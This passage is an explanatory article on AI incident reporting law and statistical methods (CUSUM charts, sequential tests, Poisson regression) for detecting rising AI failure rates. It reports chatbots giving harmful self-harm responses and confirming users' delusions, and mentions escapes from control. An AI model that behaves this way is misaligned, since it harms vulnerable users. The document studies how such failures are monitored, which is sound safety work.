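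Legal exposure is harder to deal with. As Hoefer notes, a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were too weak. These details help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but they are just as useful to someone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some organizations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend lower reporting costs and strong conflict-of-interest standards.

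Fear of the consequences may also lead developers to write vaguer reports, classify borderline cases as harmless or stop looking for problems they would have to disclose. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about risk assessments. If a company has to report only what its assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company benefits from doing a poor one. This makes a failure rate harder to track than an overload of reports does, because hiring more people to read reports doesn't help a government count events that nobody recorded.

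GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and honestly. American aviation has long had a similar scheme. Pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and if they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't punish them for an unintentional violation. The scheme yields many useful lessons, but its managers warn that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. If the government wanted to measure trends in AI incidents, it would therefore need to make reporting mandatory as well. The safe harbour should also protect only the act of reporting, so that companies can't escape liability for harming someone by reporting it.

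*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A legislature can set more than one reporting threshold.

### Prompt reports and periodic totals

Drug regulation combines two levels of reporting. In the United States, a drug company must report a side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days if it is serious and unexpected (not listed on the drug's label). Other side effects go into periodic reports, which the company files every three months for the first three years after approval and then once a year. Many countries use a format for periodic reports that also includes an estimate of how many patients took the drug, so regulators can relate the number of cases to exposure.

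An AI law could follow the same pattern by requiring developers to report deaths, stolen weights and escapes from control within days, and to send a quarterly table of how many less severe events occurred in each category and how many conversations or agent runs they monitored. In the opening example, the reports due within days would rise from 0.1 to 0.8 a month, while the quarterly total would rise from about 300 to 2,400. A count of 300 typically varies by about 17 by chance, so regulators would usually notice even a 25% increase.

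Arnold and Llerena propose a similar division, with prompt reports for a small number of the most severe incidents and a more relaxed schedule for many others, including cases like the Hugging Face breach. Where a prompt report would distract staff from containing an incident, the developer could send a short notice first and the details later. They also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that a company that looks hard for problems doesn't suffer for finding them.

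SB 53 already requires large developers to send California a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The legislature could also require these summaries to include a table of counts and exposure. New York's new office may be able to require such a table through its rule-making powers.

Periodic totals would reduce overload, since a regulator would read one table instead of hundreds of reports. They would also limit legal risk by revealing less about each event. But the totals would be useful only if developers reported each category separately, disclosed changes to their monitors and definitions, and let an auditor check a sample of the underlying cases. Otherwise, a developer could keep its totals flat by reclassifying events.

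Quarterly totals can also delay warnings. If a dangerous failure became eight times as common in the first week of January, the regulator might not hear of it until April or May. A law could require a prompt report whenever a count rises sharply, even if no single event is severe. The FDA once had such a rule for serious side effects that were already on the label, but dropped it in 1997 because the reports had done little to reveal safety problems in time. Such a rule might work better for AI because developers can often count events in their own logs, whereas drug companies depend largely on doctors and patients to tell them about side effects. The developer would need to know how many events to expect normally and how much that number varies by chance.

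## Telling a rising failure rate from more use or more reporting

When the number of reported failures doubles, the system may be failing more often, but people may also be using it more, noticing more of its failures or reporting more of those they notice. As before, the expected count is the product of four factors:

reported failures = exposure × failure rate × probability of detection × probability of reporting.

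In this invented example, each row after the first doubles one factor and leaves the others alone:

| | Conversations a month | Failure rate | Share detected | Share of those reported | Actual failures | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 0.01% | 40% | 25% | 1,000 | 100 |
| More use | 20 million | 0.01% | 40% | 25% | 2,000 | 200 |
| Higher failure rate | 10 million | 0.02% | 40% | 25% | 2,000 | 200 |
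| Better detection | 10 million | 0.01% | 80% | 25% | 1,000 | 200 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 0.01% | 40% | 50% | 1,000 | 200 |

Better detection or more reporting can double the count of reported failures even if no more failures occur. The count also doubles if use, the failure rate, the share of failures detected and the share of those reported each grow by 19%, because 1.19⁴ is about 2.

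Because the factors multiply, an analyst can divide out the ones they can measure. If reports rise sixfold while the number of conversations in the usage logs triples, the other three factors have together doubled. To check the failure rate directly, the developer can have the same reviewers read random samples of conversations from both periods, which removes the effect of reporting and most of the effect of detection. The developer can also plant known failures in the logs to test whether the detector has improved. To check reporting, an analyst can compare the failures a company has confirmed internally with those it passed on. If many new reports describe old failures, people have probably become more willing to report.

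People often report only a tiny share of cases, so a change of a few percentage points in that share has a large effect on the number of reports. Mengesha and colleagues examined complaints to the FBI about investment fraud, which rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that share had risen to 7.3%, complaints would have grown by half with no increase in victims.

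### Reports of child abuse material

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of online child sexual abuse in the United States. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and these contained no actionable information. The 22-fold rise in reports from 2024 to 2025 therefore doesn't show that misuse of AI grew by as much.

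According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, all of Amazon's roughly 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 came from automatic scans of AI training data for copies of known images. Amazon said none of the material was AI-generated. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, six times the 2024 figure. Just over 7,000 of the reports concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material.

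A new law can also increase reporting. After Congress made online companies report child sex trafficking, reports in that category rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 a year later, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*. The law is a far more likely explanation than a tenfold increase in trafficking within a year.

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose about 80-fold between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*, which cites Wired. ChatGPT's consumer traffic grew nearly sixfold over about the same time, so the other three factors must account for a roughly 14-fold rise. Some of that rise may come from OpenAI filing several reports about the same user or piece of content. An outsider would need to know when the company introduced or improved its detectors to work out how much of the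 rest comes from more misuse.

### Chatbots and self-harm in the United States

Researchers can sometimes estimate exposure and failures without relying on reports. Mengesha and colleagues did this for conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while the number of conversations tripled to 12 million.

The researchers started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States. To include other companies' chatbots, they divided the number of US users by OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. This gave 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

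The researchers next used an estimate from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to all platforms, which gave about 51,000 US users a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. They then converted these numbers to monthly conversations and added them up for each year.

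Finally, they multiplied each month's conversations by the share of bad responses, which they inferred from OpenAI's test results. They assumed a share of 60% through July 2025, 20% in August and September (after GPT-5's release), and 8% from October (after an update). This produced the fall in harm per exposure (bad responses per conversation) from 60% to 33%, or about 0.56 of its earlier level.

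The fall in harm per exposure depends almost entirely on the assumed 60%, 20% and 8%. Harm and exposure are both calculated from the same estimate of conversations, so most errors in that estimate cancel. If the true share of users were 0.3% in both years, both totals would double and harm per exposure would still fall to 0.56. If the share had been 0.075% in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025, bad responses would have grown 3.3-fold instead of 1.7-fold, but harm per exposure would have fallen by the same amount.

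The annual totals also hide a reversal within 2025. The same inputs imply that bad responses peaked at about 600,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the level of January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a spike followed by a reversal as steady change.

### How certain the fall is

The researchers guessed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. With these margins, the 95% range for harm per exposure runs from 0.18 to 1.73 times the earlier level, so an increase is possible. Their simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating" (a fall despite rising exposure), 9.8% to "escalating" (a rise in both) and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

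These weights are not simple probabilities. Under the same margins, harm per exposure falls noticeably in about 82% of simulated cases and rises noticeably in about 14%. The method uses the difference, about 68%, as the confidence in the direction and labels the rest unclassifiable. Someone who accepts the researchers' margins should therefore put the chance of a noticeable fall at about 82%.

The margins are open to question. The simulation draws the errors in harm and exposure independently, although both estimates use the same user numbers, so it overstates that part of the uncertainty. But it doesn't test the assumptions behind the percentages of bad responses.

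OpenAI chose its test cases because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high. If real conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, with the same percentage change between them.

OpenAI's other figures also suggest that the share of bad responses fell, but they differ on how much. The company estimated that its October update and other safeguards reduced faulty responses about self-harm in real traffic by 65%, close to the 60% drop (from 20% to 8%) that the researchers assumed. But when clinicians compared 630 responses to difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer bad answers than the older GPT-4o, while the researchers' figures imply 87% fewer. If the share of bad responses had fallen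 by 52% in August and stayed there, harm per exposure in 2025 would have been about 71% of the 2024 level, and the total number of bad responses would have reached about 5.2 million.

The assumption that OpenAI's figures fit every company is harder to check. By late 2025, other platforms had about 40% of the traffic, and as of May 2026 Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini. If the other chatbots had kept giving bad responses 60% of the time while ChatGPT improved, harm per exposure across all platforms would still have fallen, to about 73% of its earlier level. There would have been no fall only if the other chatbots had responded badly in practically every such conversation throughout 2025.

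Differences between platforms' users could matter more. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. It is popular with teenagers, and its characters tend to agree with users. If its users are much more likely to discuss suicide, weighting platforms by web traffic gives it too little weight. An overall fall could then coincide with a rise among teenagers, which is why Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying teenagers and character platforms separately.

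Future figures may not show whether the failure rate is rising either. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods, and that later measurements may not be comparable. If the next published figure is 0.2%, readers will need to know whether OpenAI has remeasured the earlier period in the same way.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, classified real conversations instead of combining public figures. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

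A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, grading each kind from none to severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild potential for distorting the user's view of reality, while confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

The 0.076% quoted earlier is the share of conversations with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, the most common severe kind. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who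 regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations.

Claude models classified the conversations. The first screening stage kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs, and more than 95% of the later ratings were within one severity level of a human's. That accuracy is good enough to find broad patterns, but the severe category may still contain errors, since a rating one level too high turns a moderate case into a severe one.

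One week of conversations can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. So the researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

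The researchers used the same classifier for every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise. But the six riskiest subjects grew as a share of rated conversations, which alone would raise the overall rate, by the same mechanism as in Simpson's paradox. To check whether this shift explained the whole rise, the researchers measured the rate within those six subjects and found that it had risen too.

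Broad subjects can still hide a change in what people talk about. If users asking about relationships moved from birthday messages to break-ups, the failure rate within that subject would rise even if Claude responded to each kind of request exactly as before.

The failure rate among rated conversations can also rise when the number of failures hasn't, because users decide which conversations to rate. As models improve, fewer people complain about basic errors, so other problems make up a larger share of the ratings. If 300 of 10,000 rated conversations show potential for disempowerment, the rate is 3%. If better answers then eliminate 2,500 ordinary complaints, the same 300 make up 4% of the remaining 7,500.

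Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more thumbs up than average. Part of the rise could therefore come from satisfied users rating more often. Complaints are also a poor way to track such failures, since users may be pleased when Claude confirms their false beliefs.

Signs of severe distress and other vulnerability among users increased over the same period. People may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. The June rise began soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause. The data are good evidence that these problems became more common among rated conversations, but only weak evidence that Claude became more likely to cause them. Repeating the December study on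 another random week, with the same classifier, would remove the effect of who gives ratings.

### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators often receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took the drug. One way to look for problems is disproportionality analysis, which compares the share of a drug's reports that concern one side effect with the same share for other drugs. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the standard calculations. They also work for an invented set of reports about chatbots:

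| | Encouraged a delusion | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Delusions account for 3% of the reports about Chatbot A and 1% of those about other chatbots. Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3. The reporting odds ratio, (30/970) / (100/9,900), is 3.06, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.0 to 4.6. Under a common rule, a combination of chatbot and failure counts as a signal if it has at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1.

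The calculation works without data on how much people use the chatbots. If Chatbot A gains ten times as many users and nothing else changes, its counts of delusions and other failures both rise tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. Differences in detection and reporting also cancel, as long as they affect delusions and other failures equally.

But the odds ratio is not a failure rate, and it can be misleading about growth. If every kind of failure becomes three times as common at Chatbot A, the ratio stays the same. If Chatbot A's other failures halve and it encourages delusions as often as before, the ratio doubles to 6.1, even though the chatbot has improved. If an outage produces 2,000 extra complaints about Chatbot A, the ratio falls to 1.0 and the signal disappears. Cutroneo and colleagues call this last problem competition bias, or masking, and recommend repeating the analysis without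 the competing reports.

### When publicity changes the reports

The assumption that reporting habits cancel out fails when one product gets publicity for one kind of failure. If a news story about Chatbot A makes its users three times as likely to report delusions, the 30 reports become 90 and the odds ratio rises to 9.2, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Drug safety researchers call this notoriety bias.

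A likely example is semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. In July 2023, European regulators began reviewing reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking drugs of this type. *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* (Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues, 2026) examined how reports to the FDA changed around that time. Panic attacks appeared in 6.7 of every 10,000 semaglutide reports from 2018 to 2022 and in 42.0 of every 10,000 in 2023 and 2024. Compared with all other drugs, the reporting odds ratio was 0.76 before July 2023 and 3.50 afterwards.

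The researchers also tracked two other diabetes drugs. The share of reports mentioning panic attacks rose from 3.7 to 10.9 per 10,000 for dulaglutide, which works in the same way as semaglutide, and fell from 5.8 to 3.7 for empagliflozin, which works differently. Publicity about one type of drug could explain this pattern. So could a change in patients, since semaglutide's use for weight loss was growing, and adjusting for age, sex and the reason for treatment reduced the later ratio from 3.50 to 2.15. In the placebo-controlled trials that Melamed and colleagues reviewed, panic attacks affected 3 of 2,116 people on semaglutide and 2 of 1,261 on placebo. The trials show no sign of extra risk, but they had too few cases to rule it out.

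Analysts can test for the effect of publicity by separating reports from before and after the news, as this study did, or by comparing groups of reporters. *Psychiatric Safety Signals of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* compared groups of reporters for the same type of drug. The signal for suicidal thoughts remained, and was larger, in reports from health professionals, which suggested that publicity might not fully explain it. But doctors follow drug warnings too, so publicity can also affect their reports.

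Both tests would be harder to apply to AI incident databases. Most of their entries come from news coverage, so publicity affects whether an incident appears. Many kinds of failure also have too few entries to divide by date or source.

Knowing how many people used a product can allow a better test of risk than comparing reports alone. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* compared semaglutide with three other drugs and found reporting odds ratios between 3.9 and 5.6 for suicidal thoughts. The FDA (2026) later pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials covering 107,910 patients and separately examined insurance claims from 2.2 million people who had started one of two types of diabetes drug. It knew how many people had taken each drug, and it found no increased risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the trials or of intentional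 self-harm in the claims. In January 2026 it asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from the weight-loss versions. An AI developer can make this kind of comparison far more quickly because its logs already record usage.

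## Detecting growth from small counts in deployment data

A developer whose logs record both failures and usage can test whether a failure rate has risen. Suppose a chatbot fails twice in one month and 8 times in the next, with the same number of conversations in each. If the failure rate stayed the same, each of the 10 failures was equally likely to fall in either month. The chance that 8 or more would fall in the second month is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or about 0.055.

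Statisticians call this the exact conditional test because it treats the total of 10 as fixed. The p-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and a developer who would have been equally interested in a fall has to double it to 0.11. With counts this small, only a large difference between the months gives a p-value below 0.05. If the first month has no failures, the second must have at least five.

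A result that misses the cut-off is not evidence that the rate stayed the same. If the true rate quadruples, from an average of 2 failures a month to 8, this test detects the increase only 48% of the time. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty better. *Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals applied to the error evaluation* (2009) explains how to compute a binomial interval for the second month's share of the failures and convert each end, *p*, into a ratio of rates, *p*/(1 − *p*). With 2 failures in the first month and 8 in the second, the interval for the share is 44% to 97%, which puts the second month's rate at between 0.8 and 39 times the first month's.

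*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) shows that the test also works when exposure changes. If the months have exposures *e*₁ and *e*₂ and the failure rate is unchanged, each failure falls in the second month with probability *e*₂/(*e*₁ + *e*₂). If the second month had twice as many conversations as the first, that probability is two-thirds, and 8 or more of the 10 failures would fall in the second month 30% of the time. If it had half as many conversations as the first, this would happen only 0.3% of the time.

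### Poisson regression

With more than two periods, an analyst can fit a growth rate to all the counts at once. Poisson regression assumes that

ln(expected failures) = ln(exposure) + *a* + *bt*,

where *t* is the month and the failure rate grows by a factor of e^*b* each month. The exposure term has no coefficient to estimate, so doubling the number of conversations doubles the expected failures. Here is an invented record:

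| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (millions) | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Failures | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 |

In the best fit, the failure rate grows 18% a month, with a 95% interval from −4% to 46%. Even with 40 failures and a sevenfold rise in the monthly count, the analyst can't rule out a constant failure rate. Without the exposure term, the same calculation gives 48% a month, with an interval from 20% to 82%, because it doesn't separate growth in traffic from growth in the failure rate.

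The analyst can add terms to the regression for other changes, such as a new detector or a different mix of languages. But if the new detector came into use just as the failure rate began to rise, no regression can separate the two effects.

### Overdispersion

The two-count test and the regression both assume that failures occur independently. If failures come in groups, the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts (overdispersion). Suppose every failure in the first example belongs to a pair, because users who get a bad answer ask again and get another. The developer then has one pair in the first month and four in the second, and the probability of a split at least that lopsided is 0.19 instead of 0.055.

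Failures from Anthropic's 2025 routing error clustered in this way because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong kind of server had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups.

A common correction is to estimate how much the counts scatter around the fitted curve and widen the interval accordingly. If the variance is four times the Poisson variance, the standard error doubles, and the interval in the regression example becomes −22% to 79%. Another option is a negative binomial model, which lets the underlying rate vary from month to month. But six months of data give only a rough estimate of the extra variance, so counting affected users or sessions is often better than counting individual bad responses.

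### Cumulative sum charts

A developer who checks a failure count every week needs a rule for when to investigate. The simplest is a fixed alarm level, such as 5 failures in a week. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) describes charts with this kind of rule as memoryless, because they use only the current week's count. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart also uses the counts from earlier weeks, so small excesses can add up and trigger an alarm.

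Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard formula. If *Y* is this week's count, the new sum is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *Y*ₜ − *k*), with *k* = (λ₁ − λ₀)/(ln λ₁ − ln λ₀),

where λ₀ is the normal weekly average and λ₁ is the raised average the developer wants to detect. For a baseline of 1 failure a week and a target of 2, *k* is 1/ln 2, or 1.44. The developer adds each week's failures, subtracts 1.44 and never lets the sum go below zero:

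| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

With a limit of 5, the chart signals in week eight. The fixed alarm at 5 failures per week never goes off, because no week has more than 4.

With this choice of *k*, each unit of the sum doubles the evidence for a rate of 2 failures a week over a rate of 1. A sum of 5 means that the counts since the sum was last zero are 2⁵, or 32, times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of low counts can't make it negative and hide a later rise.

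A higher limit makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. The table gives average waiting times, assuming independent failures and a sum that starts at zero:

| Rule | Time to a false alarm at 1 failure a week | Time to detect 2 failures a week |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed alarm at 4 failures | 53 weeks | 7 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 3 | 52 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Fixed alarm at 5 failures | 273 weeks | 19 weeks |
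| CUSUM, limit 5 | About 250 weeks | 9 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 7 | About 1,000 weeks | 13 weeks |

If the developer can tolerate one false alarm a year, the CUSUM chart detects a doubling only about a week sooner than a fixed alarm. If false alarms must be about five years apart, the chart detects it in half the time. The chart and the fixed alarm at 5 both take about two weeks to detect a sudden jump to 5 failures a week.

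These figures depend on knowing the baseline, which developers usually have to estimate from past counts. Heidema and colleagues designed charts to average 150 periods between false alarms, then used estimated baselines. Across the settings they tested, 40% to 60% of the charts raised false alarms more often than intended. If the baseline period has no failures, the standard calculation sets *k* and the limit to zero, so the first failure always triggers an alarm.

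One remedy is to raise the alarm limit enough that, whatever the true baseline, the false-alarm rate has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of being no higher than promised. A version that also used expert knowledge detected nine major outbreaks, with one false alarm, in records of chikungunya infections among travellers.

A developer who has just released a new model may not want to wait for the sum to build up from zero. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance during the autumn/winter wave*, which tracked daily patient numbers during the 2009 flu pandemic, started its CUSUM charts above zero. The alarm then comes sooner if something is wrong from the first day.

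### Repeated looks at ordinary tests

The false-alarm rate of a CUSUM chart already accounts for weekly checks. An ordinary significance test keeps its 5% error rate only if the analyst runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. An analyst who tests accumulating data ten times, at even intervals, and stops at the first result below 0.05 will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. An analyst who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to raise one eventually.

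Choosing the periods after seeing the data causes a similar problem. In the eight-week example, there were 4 failures in the first four weeks and 12 in the last four, and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.038. That p-value is valid if the analyst planned the comparison in advance, but too small if they tried several ways of dividing the weeks, or tested every week and stopped when the result looked alarming.

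Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix did this when testing new software because they wanted to catch faults early. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect on a monitor for AI judges. Rerunning an ordinary test on a rolling window at every new observation, which the paper describes as standard industry practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

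How much repeated testing raises the false-alarm rate depends on the number of independent chances for a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) reports a simulation in which repeated chi-squared tests on accumulating data gave 654 false alarms in 10,000 runs (6.5%), only slightly above the nominal 5%. A sequential test, designed for repeated looks, gave 37.

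### The maximized sequential probability ratio test

Vaccine safety researchers face the same problem, because they check for rare side effects every week and want to stop harm quickly. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC project, uses the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set out the calculation. If *c* is the number of events so far and μ is the number expected at the normal rate, the test statistic is

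LLR = (μ − *c*) + *c* ln(*c*/μ)

when *c* is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. This compares the best-fitting higher rate with the normal rate, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a particular increase to look for. The analyst does have to decide in advance when surveillance will end. A critical value then keeps the chance of any false alarm up to that point at 5%.

Suppose the developer in the weekly example plans to end the test when the baseline predicts 20 failures, which takes 20 weeks, and won't act on fewer than 3 failures. The critical value is then 3.29. By week eight there have been 16 failures and the baseline predicts 8, so the statistic is (8 − 16) + 16 ln 2, or 3.09. Two more failures in week nine would raise it to 3.48 and trigger the alarm. The test is a little slower than the CUSUM chart here because it counts from the beginning, including the quiet weeks before the rise.

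Without the minimum of 3 failures, the critical value would be 3.63, and a single failure in the first 100 minutes would raise an alarm. Kulldorff and Silva show that the minimum also raises the chance of detecting a doubled rate from 92% to 94% and cuts the average time to an alarm from 7.0 to 6.6 weeks at this baseline. The chance of detecting a 50% increase is only 49%, so a developer worried about smaller rises should plan a longer surveillance period.

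MaxSPRT is still in use, for example on monthly data in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that the Poisson version assumes the analyst knows the baseline exactly. It also covers records that change after a test. An analyst can add events discovered late without raising the false-alarm rate, but has to adjust the critical value when recorded events turn out not to be real. AI developers would need the same adjustment when reviewers overturn earlier findings.

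A sequential test doesn't correct for changes in data collection. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial in which an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had suggested the opposite. Recorded seizures had been rising over the years, most likely because data collection had improved.

### Anytime-valid tests and confidence sequences

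An anytime-valid test doesn't need a planned end. The analyst can check the results after every failure and stop or continue at any point, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level.

The test works like a series of fair bets against the claim that the failure rate is normal, placed by a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units therefore justifies an alarm at the 5% level.

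Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, spread the bets over many possible increases and decreases in the rate. With their simplest setting, the wealth after *n* failures, when the baseline predicts μ, is

*M* = *n*! e^μ / (1 + μ)^(*n*+1).

After 16 failures with 8 expected, the test statistic is only 3.7. If failures continued at two a week, it would pass 20 in week 13, five weeks after the CUSUM alarm. The developer waits longer but gets a stronger guarantee, because this test has a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm, while a CUSUM chart will raise one if it runs long enough.

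The rates that the test hasn't rejected form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average rate. After eight weeks, the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.9 failures a week, which includes the baseline of 1. An ordinary exact interval runs from 1.1 to 3.2 and excludes the baseline, but it is valid only if the developer had planned to look only in week eight.

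Software companies use such tests in canary releases, in which a small, randomly chosen share of users gets a new version first. Lindon and Malek compare the two versions by tracking which one each new event comes from. If the new version has 10% of the traffic and the same failure rate, each failure has a 10% chance of coming from it. Busy and quiet hours affect both versions equally, so they don't change this probability.

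With *a* failures from the old version, *b* from the new one and a new-version share of traffic *q*, their test statistic can take the form

*a*! *b*! / [(*a* + *b* + 1)! (1 − *q*)^*a* *q*^*b*].

If three of the first five failures come from a version with 10% of the traffic, the test statistic is 20.6, which is enough for an alarm. A smaller difference takes longer to detect. If two versions get equal traffic and have 2 and 8 failures, the statistic is only 2.1. At the same fourfold ratio, the developer would need 5 and 20 failures for an alarm.

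In one canary release at an internet streaming company, a bug affected about 60% of devices. The engineers counted successful starts of a film or programme, and the test detected the drop in less than a second. The test was that fast because the fault was severe and the number of events was huge. Any test would have far less data on a failure that happens once a week.

The guarantees also fail if the data don't meet the assumptions. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that conversations with a deployed model depend on one another, because users adapt to earlier answers and developers update the model and its tools. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real forecasting data through a related type of detector, which raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends publishing how often a detector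 raises an alarm on clean data. It also found that the harm came from the automatic response to the alarms, which is a good reason to have people investigate before a system changes itself.

A change in an AI judge can trigger a false alarm too. Li addresses this by having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. Since those answers never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. This method identified a silent change in the judge's version in all 60 runs.

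Counting methods also require someone to have defined the failure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes monitors that learn from past data what seems to be changing and bet on it. On three datasets, including notes from an AI system that documents medical visits, these monitors detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed measure. They could help a developer notice a new kind of failure, which staff would then have to define and count.

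### Time-between-failures charts

When a failure happens only a few times a year, weekly counts are nearly all zero. The developer can instead record how many conversations pass between one failure and the next. Counting conversations rather than days also removes the effect of changing traffic.

Suppose the normal rate is one failure in 10 million conversations. If failures are independent, the chance that the gap between one failure and the next is shorter than *x* million conversations is 1 − e^(−*x*/10). At the normal rate, an alarm for gaps under about 100,000 conversations would be triggered by 1% of gaps. But even if the failure rate rose fivefold, only 5% of gaps would trigger it.

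Measuring how many conversations it takes to see several failures is far more informative than measuring a single gap between failures, though the developer has to wait longer. If the failure rate has not changed, four failures counted from a fixed starting point take 40 million conversations on average, and they take fewer than 8.2 million only 1% of the time. If the rate has risen fivefold, they take fewer than 8.2 million 59% of the time.

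These charts need an accurate date and exposure total for each failure. A failure discovered late splits one gap into two shorter ones, which can create an alarm about the past. For example, the fourth incident that Anthropic found in its records of cybersecurity tests was older than the three it already knew about.

### Comparing the methods

The times for the weekly example assume two failures a week after week eight.

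| Method | Data needed | Speed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact two-count test | Two counts and their exposures | At the end of the second period | Repeated looks cause false alarms |
| Poisson regression | Counts and exposures for several periods | After several periods | Clustered failures make the interval too narrow |
| CUSUM chart | Regular counts and a baseline | Week 8 in the example | A wrong baseline changes the false-alarm rate |
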